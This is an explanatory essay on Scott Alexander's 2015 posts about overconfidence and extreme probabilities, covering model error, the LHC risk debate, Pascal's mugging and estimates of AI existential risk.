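# Scott Alexander's "On Overconfidence" and the case against extreme probabilities for speculative risks

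## Extreme confidence and model error before 2015

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who wrote on the forum LessWrong from 2009 and later on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. In August 2015 he published two posts on the blog arguing that almost nobody can reasonably put the chance of advanced AI, or of an AI catastrophe, at one in a million, because the chance that they have reasoned badly is far higher. People who disagree with him mostly think that doubt about an argument is not in itself a reason to expect the catastrophe.

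Most of the ideas in those posts date from 2007 to 2010, when a few forum writers and Oxford philosophers developed them through examples such as a particle collider, lottery tickets and a thought experiment about a mugger.

### Calibration and the million-statement test

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, from 0 to 1. Someone is well calibrated if their credences match how often they are right. In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of asking a hundred people for ten statements each that they hold with 99% confidence. If these people are well calibrated, about 10 of the 1,000 statements will be wrong. Alexander's *Probability and Predictions* (2017), a collection of his essays, gives the actual error rate on true/false trivia questions as about 20%, which would mean about 200 wrong statements. Psychologists call this gap overconfidence.

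Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose essays LessWrong formed around, then applied the same reasoning to near-certain claims. If you claim to be 99.99% sure of something, you imply that you could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. At 99.9999%, it's a million statements, or roughly a year of talking for 16 hours a day. A million claims about prime numbers, all checked by one good method, wouldn't count as independent, because Yudkowsky wants a new procedure for each statement. On those terms, he doubted that anyone could reach even 99.99% for claims like "53 is a prime number".

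In September 2008 Yudkowsky applied the test to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was starting up. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

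Admitting this is uncomfortable because it seems to commit you to at least a one-in-a-million chance of doom from any machine that somebody worries about. One commenter under the post went further and suggested about one in a thousand for any danger that a small minority of scientists warns of. Another objected that there could easily be more than a thousand mutually exclusive theories of how the Earth gets destroyed, so their probabilities would add up to more than 100%. The mistake, if it is one, is called privileging the hypothesis, which means giving serious weight to one arbitrary possibility out of very many without evidence that singles it out.

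A different reader said they could pass the test. They argued that cosmic rays have long hit the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider produces, so they could easily make a million statements this safe. Someone then pointed out a flaw in the usual version of the cosmic-ray argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass harmlessly through the Earth, while some of those made in a collider would be slow enough to stay. The reader hadn't known of any such mechanism. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had by then rebuilt the safety case using white dwarfs and neutron stars, so the reader was right about the collider but had relied on a faulty argument.

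### The case for stating tiny probabilities anyway

In *Advancing Certainty*, the LessWrong member komponisto (2010) argues that the picture of a million statements had misled people. komponisto quotes Yudkowsky's admission and observes that anyone who spent months doing nothing but pontificating would make mistakes from exhaustion, which has nothing to do with black holes. On this view, a probability measures the strength of the evidence, not the speaker's stamina or modesty. komponisto suggests instead imagining that you program your model of the world into a computer, feed in the data from thousands of cases, and count how many of its verdicts are wrong.

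The more serious part of komponisto's objection is that the chance of a model being wrong is itself a probability, so it needs reasons like any other, and "science has been wrong before" isn't one. The Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that evolution by natural selection was impossible, but we now know what he got wrong and can avoid repeating it, which weakens his failure as evidence against today's physics. On the collider, komponisto considers privileging the hypothesis the greater danger and would state whatever tiny probability the model produces.

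This seems about half right. Computers don't get tired, but people write the models, and a measured tendency to be too sure on hard questions is a reason for doubt even when nobody can identify the particular mistake. A commenter made roughly this reply, and another participant granted that such experiments should move physicists' probabilities by some amount, but it is less clear how much. Suppose physicists calculate an extremely small probability that a marble statue will spontaneously wave its arm. Nobody wants to raise that to one in a hundred because people do badly on trivia quizzes. But if you saw the statue wave, you would start to suspect a prank with a sawn-off duplicate arm. The commenter who brought this up put the probability of such a prank at maybe one in a million, which is still vastly higher than the physicists' figure.

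The same thread contains what looks like the best counterexample to the million-statement test. If you couldn't make a million statements like "I will not win the lottery", each with its own separate reasoning, without ever being wrong, then by the test you apparently can't be more than 99.9999% sure of losing. Since the jackpot is worth much more than a million times the price of a ticket, you should then buy one.

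A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* found the error. You may well have made an arithmetic mistake (the commenter put the chance of the arithmetic being right between 90% and 99.9%), but that isn't evidence that you will win. The commenter wrote, "If your calculation is wrong, the prior should be approximately correct", where the prior is your credence before weighing the calculation. Your ticket is still one of a hundred million, and another commenter pointed out that no mistake in reasoning about the lottery can raise its chances above that.

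### Inside and outside an argument

Alexander generalized this at the end of the same year. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander 2010) imagines that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight has built an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and that you know nothing else about the race. Alexander thinks you should be much less sure than that, since more than once in a billion times a political scientist will write a model that has no relation to reality, or a staff member will swap the two candidates' numbers when putting them online. The model's one-in-a-billion chance of an upset is the probability *inside* the argument, which assumes that the argument is sound. You should instead hold the probability *outside* the argument, which allows for the chance that it isn't.

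Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, all at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already written the idea down as a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Write E for the catastrophe and M for "the report's argument or model is sound" (their own letters are X and A). Then

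P(E) = P(M) × P(E|M) + P(not M) × P(E|not M)

where the upright bar means "given that". The report supplies only P(E|M). Everything else is up to the reader.

Suppose P(E|M) is one in a billion and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. Suppose also that, if the model is wrong, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. Then

P(E) = 0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred thousand times the report's figure, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The report could have said one in a trillion and the answer would hardly have moved.

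Now keep everything the same, except that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance even if the model is wrong:

P(E) = 0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.000000001 = 0.000000001

The model is as unreliable as before, but its unreliability does not change the estimate. The result therefore depends on P(E|not M), the probability of the event if the model is wrong, and showing that people make mistakes is not enough to establish that probability.

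Ord and colleagues collect good evidence of how often people make mistakes. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and papers are retracted only for flaws that somebody notices. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

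An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an older machine at Brookhaven in New York, bounded the risk from strange matter at two in a billion per year. The argument takes around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance that it fails somewhere, which is far more than two in a billion. Five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but observers can only find themselves on planets that survived, so they would see the same thing in a universe where planets often get destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom's repair of the argument gets less attention. It put the accelerator risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the old bound. The black-hole argument also turned out to have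 a flaw, and the repaired version reached the same conclusion as the original. Two cases are too few to show whether P(E|not M) is one in a thousand or one in a billion, but they suggest that a flaw in a safety argument usually doesn't mean the danger is real.

### What to believe when the argument fails

An obvious objection is that model errors run in both directions. The bug in the election model may have made it too cautious, in which case the incumbent's real chance is even better than the model's figure. Ord and colleagues answer that when P(E|M) is extremely low, practically any value of P(E|not M) will be higher, so the total can only go up. That is plausible for most catastrophes, but it doesn't establish how much higher P(E|not M) is, and in the lottery example it sometimes isn't higher at all.

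Alexander's better answer is that when an argument fails, you return to your prior. With two candidates and no other information, the prior is 50%. If there is a 1% chance that the election model is worthless, the challenger's chance is about 1% of 50%, or one in 200. He notes that incumbents in Congress win around 90% of the time, which would lower the challenger's chance to about one in 1,000. In a lottery with a billion people, Bob's prior is one in a billion. The lottery might be rigged, but you have no more reason to think that somebody rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is still one in a billion.

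If you are 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can lower your probability by a factor of at most about a hundred, however extreme its conclusion. Alexander applied this rule to LessWrong commenters who had used cosmic rays to put the chance of an LHC disaster at one in 10^25, and to a creationist who had calculated that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance were 10^4,478,296 to one and concluded that God had made it. The creationist's arithmetic was probably right, but it didn't describe how life actually began, and the creationist hadn't allowed for the chance that the model was wrong.

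Unlike a coin flip or a lottery with a known number of tickets, a new collider destroying the Earth has no obvious prior probability, and Alexander doesn't offer one. Ord and colleagues start instead from the risk society would accept. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people (at 2008 numbers), so if society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the total probability has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even on the generous assumption that the safety argument has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it is flawed, P(E|not M), has to be below 0.15%. They think it "overly bold" to assume so without a substantive argument.

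A reader named Randall, commenting under Bruce Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), objected that a flaw in the reasoning would only mean that nobody has proved the LHC safe. The paper's formula already allows for that, but the objection does show that the disagreement is over the prior probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. With the commenter's one in a thousand as the prior, the collider falls just under the limit, at 650 expected deaths. If the chance of a flawed argument is also raised to one in a thousand, which Ord and colleagues consider more realistic, the figure becomes 6,500. Someone with komponisto's view of privileged hypotheses would choose a far smaller prior and get a number close to zero. Nobody in this exchange has a way to settle which prior is right.

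The paper responds to the worry that its argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. But with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply concerns how an action changes the probability of a catastrophe, which is a separate question from whether the catastrophe has any probability at all.

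### Pascal's mugging

Someone can try to exploit people who accept that they can't justify extremely small probabilities. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes tall. Nearly everyone would assign the threat a minute probability, but the number of victims is so large that multiplying it by that probability still gives an enormous expected death toll. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the reasoning, and he worried about an AI that would simply act on the result of the multiplication.

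Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replays the scene with Blaise Pascal as the victim and sums small enough to check. Pascal goes by expected value: he multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. His wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep a promise to use them. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). So the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days:

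10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics. He did better earlier, when the mugger was promising only money. He gave one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times his wallet's contents, and much less for 2,000 times, because he doubted the man had that much. Once the mugger promises magic, Pascal doesn't keep lowering his credence as the promise grows, and the mugger tries to stop him from starting too low. Before Pascal has named a figure, the mugger asks, "We are all fallible, right?" When Pascal puts the magic powers alone at one in a quadrillion, the mugger remarks on how confident Pascal must be in his ability to tell a liar from an honest man. His challenge is roughly the million-statement test. Many solutions to the puzzle have been proposed since, but Bostrom's Pascal doesn't find one, and he hands over his wallet.

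## Alexander's two posts of August 2015

Alexander wrote both posts in reply to numbers other people had used. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, spent the weekend of 31 July to 2 August 2015 at a conference for effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Matthews admired much of the movement, including its work on factory farming. But in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he complained that it was shifting from global poverty towards AI research, and that several attendees had called poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

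The comparison multiplies a small probability by a very large number of lives. Bostrom had estimated that the future could contain 10^52 human lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers. When Matthews expressed doubts, he was usually told that with so many lives at stake, even a minute chance of reducing AI risk does more good than fighting poverty, according to the article as excerpted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021). Matthews objected that by this logic you should also give $10 to a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless you pay for a spell.

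He also thought that nobody could do the multiplication, because nobody knows how much a donation helps. Perhaps $1,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety charity, cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by about 10^-17. Or perhaps it cuts it by about 10^-66. Then the expected number of lives saved is either

10^52 × 10^-17 = 10^35

or

10^52 × 10^-66 = 10^-14

The donation is either the best bargain in history or a waste of money, and Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which.

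### The tornado and the lottery tickets

Alexander replied on 12 August in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. He agreed that arguments from astronomical payoffs are philosophically shaky, and said people who work on AI risk rarely use them, which doesn't fit well with what Matthews had heard at the conference. But he thought you could easily tell which of the two probabilities was wrong, because "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number".

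To give a feeling for the number, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence. A tornado sucks the researcher into the air (10^-12 in any given second), a meteorite hits him (10^-16) and Al Qaeda blows up the building he lands on (10^-15). A newspaper reports that the 2016 presidential election was between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders (10^-4) and ended in a tie (10^-2). The researcher has also just won the Powerball lottery for the second time in a row (10^-8 for each win). Together:

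10^-12 × 10^-16 × 10^-15 × 10^-4 × 10^-2 × 10^-16 = 10^-65

Anyone who says that a donation has a 10^-66 chance of averting catastrophe is therefore saying that this story is ten times more likely.

The comparison is loose, since the first three probabilities are per second and a donation has decades in which to make a difference. Suppose the tornado, the meteorite and the bomb can each happen at any time in a century, which is about 3 × 10^9 seconds. The product then rises to roughly 3 × 10^-37. That's an enormous correction, but the story is still nearly twenty orders of magnitude less likely than Matthews's more generous figure of 10^-17. (The 10^-4 for Trump against Sanders looks overconfident too. Trump won his party's nomination the following year and Sanders came second in his.)

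Alexander accepts some uses of made-up numbers. He cites a calculation by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, in which a typical doctor saves the equivalent of 4 years of healthy life per year of work, while donating a tenth of a doctor's salary saves 300. The 4 is a rough guess, but even if it were fifty times too low, the donation would still save more. He thinks Matthews's 10^-66 fails this kind of check, because Matthews was expressing a feeling that AI charities probably won't achieve much and hadn't asked himself whether he believed anything so extreme.

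### The size of a risk and the effect of a donation

Matthews's number wasn't the probability of an AI catastrophe. It was the amount by which a donation changes that probability:

effect of donation = P(catastrophe without it) − P(catastrophe with it)

The difference between two probabilities can be far smaller than either one. Suppose a $1,000 donation has a one-in-100-million chance of leading to research that prevents a catastrophe, and the same chance of causing one by speeding up AI development. Neither probability is absurdly small, but they cancel, so the expected effect of the donation is zero. A reader raised a version of this worry under Alexander's second post, asking whether MIRI might hasten dangerous AI by thinking hard about it before anyone had built it.

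So Alexander's rule is sensible for the probability of an event, but it doesn't work for a net effect, which can be zero or negative. To defend 10^-17, or any other positive figure, you need a reason to think the money does more good than harm, and the tornado story doesn't provide one.

Near the end of *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander himself confuses the chance of a disaster with the difference a donor could make. He asks what Matthews, if he really believes in 10^-66 for AI charities, would say about giant asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of an impact fairly precisely, and it is far above 10^-66, but Matthews had asked how much difference a donor could make.

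### One in a million for human-level AI

*On Overconfidence*, which followed about a week later, concerns a more ordinary number: the chance that one person's career in AI safety would avert an existential catastrophe. The Global Priorities Project, an effective altruist research group, had put a calculator online for estimating it. The group explains in *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* that this chance is hard to guess directly, so the calculator splits it into easier parts. Users estimate the total existential risk from highly capable AI and, separately, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety research community would avert.

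The menu for the total risk ran from 90% down to 0.01%. One commenter was appalled that it went no lower, and put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. That figure is about whether the technology will arrive. Someone could be sure it will and still think it almost certainly harmless, or think it dangerous but doubt that any donation would help. The commenter's figure rules out almost any danger or benefit from donating, because AI that never arrives can't cause a catastrophe.

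Alexander starts from the trivia experiments. Besides the 20% error rate at 99% confidence, he reports that people who claim a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong are wrong 15% of the time. At one in a million they are wrong 5% of the time, which makes them 50,000 times too confident. He gives no source, but the figures probably come from experiments that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in 1977 on how often people are right when they feel virtually certain.

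In another experiment, people had to give a range that they were 98% sure contained the number of entries in the Boston phone book. They were wrong 40% of the time instead of 2%. This probably comes from work by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013, a chapter that dates from 1982) studied how well untrained people can put probabilities on unknown quantities. For a 98% range, you name one number that you think the truth has a 1% chance of falling below, and another that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. Later studies that asked for 90% ranges typically found the truth inside them only 30–60% of the time. Some critics think participants don't understand what such a range means, in which case part of the gap comes from the way researchers ask the question.

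It isn't obvious how well these experiments apply to forecasts about AI. General-knowledge questions seem to produce more overconfidence than most tasks. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or none, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. Nobody gets that feedback on predictions about the next hundred years, so someone forecasting AI is probably more like the trivia player than the weather forecaster. I think the experiments are good evidence that people who say "one in a million" usually just mean "I'm sure", but they don't give much support to any particular replacement, such as 5%.

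Alexander offers two thought experiments that readers can try on themselves. In one, the "Probability Gods" pay you a dollar every time you claim to be 999,999-in-a-million sure and are right, and take a million dollars when you are wrong. You break even only if you are wrong once in a million times. With the 5% error rate from the trivia experiments, you would win about $20 before losing the million.

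The other is the million-statement test, which Alexander illustrates with books. At 25 predictions to a page, a book as long as *War and Peace* (about 1,500 pages) holds 37,500, so a million would fill about 27 such books. To justify the commenter's figure, you would have to fill them with predictions like "there will be no superintelligent AI" and "no one will prove P = NP", and get at most one wrong. A critic can reply that the result depends on which predictions count as similar, because a million predictions that various perpetual motion machines won't work would be quite safe.

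Alexander answers that experts who call a technology impossible have a bad record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. We can't estimate the usual error rate from these examples, because they are famous for being wrong and nobody collects the cases in which experts correctly dismissed something. But if the error rate were one in a million, we would expect two such failures only in about two million dismissals.

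### What the expert survey found

If the commenter's reasoning is wrong, how likely is human-level AI? For this Alexander turns to a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. As he reports it, they gave a better than 70% chance of human-level AI within a century, a 50% chance of superintelligence if that happens, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe given human-level AI. He multiplies all three:

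0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.5%

and rounds this to 4%. But the 10% already assumes only that human-level AI exists, so the 50% shouldn't be there. The correct product is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, which helps his case.

The survey's own figures give nearly the same answer. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In the most-cited group, the median date for a 90% chance of this was 2070, and the average probability of existential catastrophe was 8%. Multiplying 90% by 8% gives about 7%. Only 29 of the hundred researchers in that group replied, and the median dates leave out anyone who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom also warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years after they are made.

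Even a poor survey makes one in a million hard to defend. Suppose the commenter is 99% sure of their own argument, and would accept the experts' 70% if it failed. The chance that the argument fails then contributes 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7%, which is 7,000 times the commenter's figure. To keep their estimate at one in a million, they would have to put the chance that their argument is wrong at about 1.4 in a million. They could instead replace the experts' 70% with their own figure, but it would have to be extremely low.

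### Darts, lotteries and neglected routes to AI

Alexander accepts some one-in-a-million claims. Being that sure of hitting red on a dartboard takes astonishing skill if half the board is red, but hardly any if all but a millionth of it is. Lottery tickets are like the nearly all-red board, so he could fill the 27 volumes with "Aaron Aaronson of Alabama will not win the lottery" and the same statement about a million other ticket holders. Someone who says that Jesus either is God or isn't, so the chance is 50%, is privileging the hypothesis by treating one small spot as half the board.

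It can be hard to tell how big the spot is. About 150 million Americans are eligible to be president, but Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 obviously wasn't one in 150 million, because the polls singled her out. For Pythagoras's theorem, Alexander counts 5,000 well-checked theorems, each about 200 years old on average, and none of them ever disproved. That makes a million theorem-years without a failure, from which he infers a rate below one per million years. (By the usual 95% standard, the count only rules out rates above about three per million.)

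Alexander never says exactly how much of the board human-level AI covers. It would be a small spot if people built machines at random, but many researchers are aiming at it. A sceptic has more room to doubt an AI catastrophe, because that also requires things to go wrong after the technology arrives. On that question, Alexander relies mostly on the survey.

Alexander's best argument against the commenter is that there are two routes to AI they may not have considered. Perhaps genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone alive, who then solve a problem no one else could. If each of those steps has a 1% chance, this route adds one in 10,000 to the probability of AI. Or perhaps most of the difficulty of building a human-level brain lies in building one at a rat's level, and the rest is a matter of scale. If that theory has a 10% chance of being right, and researchers have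 a 10% chance of reaching rat level this century, this route adds one in 100.

The percentages are invented, and anyone may lower them. But someone who gives the genetic engineering a 1% chance must give its products less than a one-in-10,000 chance of building AI to keep the total at one in a million. The argument describes routes by which AI could arrive even if the commenter is right about the obvious routes, so it goes further than pointing out that people make mistakes.

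### The bankers who said 1 in 10^135

To show what happens when people trust a model completely, Alexander tells of investment bankers who designed a trading strategy and gave it a one in 10^135 chance of failing in a given year. The strategy collapsed the next year, in 2007.

The story is probably a garbled version of a remark by David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs. In August 2007, after one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, Viniar said that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much returns usually vary. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that if losses follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, a loss that large should happen on one day in about 10^135 years. So the number comes from academics making fun of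 the remark in March 2008, and there is no sign that anyone at Goldman had forecast it.

Viniar may not have known what the phrase implied. Dowd and his co-authors report that one of them asked students and colleagues at a business school how rare a 25-standard-deviation event is, and most thought it would happen more than once in 100,000 years. They also drop a percent sign from their own figure when they calculate the odds of two such days in a row. Numbers this extreme seem to be poor evidence of what anyone believes, which was also Alexander's complaint about Matthews.

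The real episode still supports the warning about models. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of quantitative finance, examines a comparable strategy that lost about 25% in three days that August. On the bell curve, this 7-standard-deviation loss had a probability of about one in a trillion. Nassim Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), argues that after such a loss you should ask how likely the bell curve is to be right. A 10-standard-deviation loss has a probability of about 10^-23 on the bell curve. If a rival model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, then after such a loss the rival would be about 100 trillion times more likely than the bell curve, even if you had given it only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

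This works because the rival model predicts that large losses happen fairly often. Markets had crashed before, so traders had good reason to expect trouble if their model was wrong. Alexander uses the episode to dismiss appeals to "Knightian uncertainty" (uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability), since a bank loses the same dollars either way. For AI there were no earlier crashes to count, so the reason to expect trouble if the model is wrong has to come from the survey and the neglected routes.

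### Disagreement, and Alexander's own estimate

The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same prior can't disagree once they know each other's credences. Alexander proposes a weaker rule for ordinary people: two equally informed and sensible people shouldn't end up 99.9% sure of opposite things. In a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers, some 80 were at least 99.9% sure that our galaxy contains other intelligent aliens, and about 170 were at least that sure that it doesn't. Whichever group is right, at least 80 of those 250 people are wrong, when fewer than one would be expected to be wrong if they were well calibrated. Because they were all answering the same question, this is closer to one large mistake than to 80 separate ones. But unlike the trivia results, it concerns a question whose answer nobody can look up.

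The rule doesn't quite apply to the commenter, because the AI experts weren't 99.9% sure of the opposite. Alexander wasn't that sure either. He ended the post with six questions for readers and put his own answers in a simple cipher. He gave superintelligence a 25% chance of existing by 2115, somewhat below the 35% that his summary of the survey implies. His most confident answer was a one in a thousand chance that psychic powers exist.

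## Whether the argument invites Pascal's mugging

Critics say that Alexander's advice leads directly to Pascal's mugging. If nobody may assign a claim a probability of one in a million without excellent reasons, frightening stories become hard to dismiss. Suppose a stranger says that ten trillion people will die unless you hand over your wallet. You can't prove that he is lying, and Alexander has warned you against being too sure, so you give his claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true. That still comes to ten million expected deaths. Critics say that the case for worrying about AI works the same way.

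### Alexander's replies

Alexander expected the objection that his argument invites Pascal's mugging, and he answered it in a list at the end of his Slate Star Codex post *On Overconfidence*. His first reply is that extreme confidence won't protect you, because whoever makes the offer can raise the payoff. However sure you are that there is no God, someone can describe a heaven good enough to outweigh your confidence.

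The arithmetic supports him. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10^16 and lost his wallet to a promise of 10^18 happy days. If he had said one in 10^30, a promise of 10^32 days would have had the same effect:

10^-30 × 10^32 − 1 = 99 happy days

The fourteen extra zeros cost the mugger nothing.

But the reply only works if someone can raise the stakes at will, and Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives is enormous but fixed. A 10^-6 chance of saving those lives is worth 10^46 of them, while a 10^-60 chance is worth a hundred-millionth of one life. Anyone entitled to the second probability could ignore the subject. Alexander's rule excludes that probability, so it does make a difference in the case he cares about.

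Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had complained about this a year earlier in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). He describes people who consider the claim that a donation will save 10^50 lives. They don't feel confident enough to give the claim a probability below one in a million, so they credit the donation with saving 10^44 expected lives. They start by admitting that they have no idea and end up certain that one charity is overwhelmingly better than the rest. Karnofsky also noticed the problem from the collider debate, that the probabilities of rival possibilities can add up to more than 100%. If two million rival gods each get a probability of at least one in a million, the total is at least 200%.

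Alexander's second reply deals with the rival gods, using the example of sacrificing a pig on an obsidian altar to Zar'xul, who does awful things to people who don't make the sacrifice. Taking that seriously would be privileging the hypothesis, since nothing distinguishes Zar'xul from all the other gods somebody could invent. But Alexander accepts that his argument requires the "crazy" idea of worrying about a sudden feedback loop that heats the planet far more than climate models predict.

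His third reply is that a small risk calls for a proportionately small response. He cites a figure, which he hadn't checked, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that ten times as many researchers were studying dung beetles as AI risk. He suggests that if AI is a one-in-a-thousand risk and not a one-in-a-million risk, perhaps the two fields should be the same size, which "hardly means retooling civilization around it".

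This is reassuring, but an expected-value calculation supports a larger response. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2015 means 7 million expected deaths, which seems to justify considerably more research than dung beetles receive. If the calculation includes 10^52 future lives, it could justify devoting almost everything we have to the risk. Alexander is probably better read as saying that the field was too small, which doesn't depend on the 10^52 figure.

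He also points out that people already act on risks this small. The geological record suggests that an asteroid big enough to destroy the biosphere hits about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting in the next century is about one in a million. Alexander suspects that people listen to arguments about asteroids because the subject sounds dignified, whereas AI sounds like *The Terminator*.

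### What would stop a mugger

Pascal can keep his wallet if his credence falls as fast as the promised payoff rises. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a forum post, says that for any finite payoff, the probability must be low enough to keep the expected utility below the cost of paying. If the wallet is worth one happy day, Pascal's credence in a promise of *N* happy days has to stay below 1/*N*. A slower fall isn't enough. If his credence were one over the square root of *N*, for example, he would give a promise of 10^18 days one chance in 10^9, and the promise would be worth a billion days to him. Bostrom's Pascal did keep lowering his credence while the mugger was promising only money, but it is less clear why a wizard who can provide 10^18 days should be ten times less likely to be able to provide 10^19.

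Another way to avoid the mugging is to limit how good any outcome can be. If nothing is worth more than a million happy days, Pascal's one chance in 10^16 is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford thesis, points out that the standard axioms behind expected utility theory require such a limit anyway. But she also shows that combining a limit with the view that a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing sometimes means choosing an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

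A third approach is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat them as zero whatever is at stake. Kosonen finds that people who do this have trouble avoiding "money pumps", sequences of choices that leave them with a guaranteed loss. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes ignoring low objective chances from ignoring low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Someone who ignores only the low credences could take the asteroid's one-in-a-million probability seriously, because it comes from a measured frequency, and still disregard a one-in-a-million estimate that somebody made up.

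Refusing all three remedies also has bad consequences. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a flip of a coin heavily biased towards tails. Humanity gets an immense number of happy planets if it lands heads, but otherwise everyone on Earth suffers fifty years of agony and Satan repeats the offer. The chance of any heads in 20 million flips is far below one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Pascal accepts every time, because Satan can always make the prize large enough for accepting to maximize expected utility. This policy almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture, even though people often defend it on the grounds that it works out best in the long run.

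Karnofsky's own solution doesn't require him to give the mugger any particular tiny probability. He treats each way of estimating an action's value as a model with an estimate *e* and an uncertainty *u*, and gives uncertain models less weight. In the simplest case, with two independent models and bell-curve errors, the combined estimate is

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Suppose a speculative calculation puts the benefit of a donation at 1,000 lives saved, give or take 1,000, while experience with ordinary charities suggests 1 life, give or take 1. The combined estimate is about 1.001 lives. If the mugger raises the promise to 10^44 lives, and the uncertainty rises with it, the combined estimate moves even closer to 1. Karnofsky would still happily pay a dollar for a *reliable* 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how valuable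 an outcome can be might refuse.

The weakness in Karnofsky's argument is its reliance on bell curves. His worked example uses distributions that allow for extreme outcomes, and he reports medians because the means come out unrealistically high. He believes the same conclusions hold for means, but expected value is a mean, so this is where the argument is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

### Whether anyone argues from tiny probabilities

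Matthews had heard the Pascalian argument at the 2015 conference. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey, 2015) objects that MIRI had rejected the argument years before, and that MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle. Carey also quotes Rob Wiblin, one of the conference speakers, who compares work on existential risk with volunteering for a US presidential campaign. A volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the election, and Wiblin has never heard anyone reject campaigning because it combines a low probability with a large benefit.

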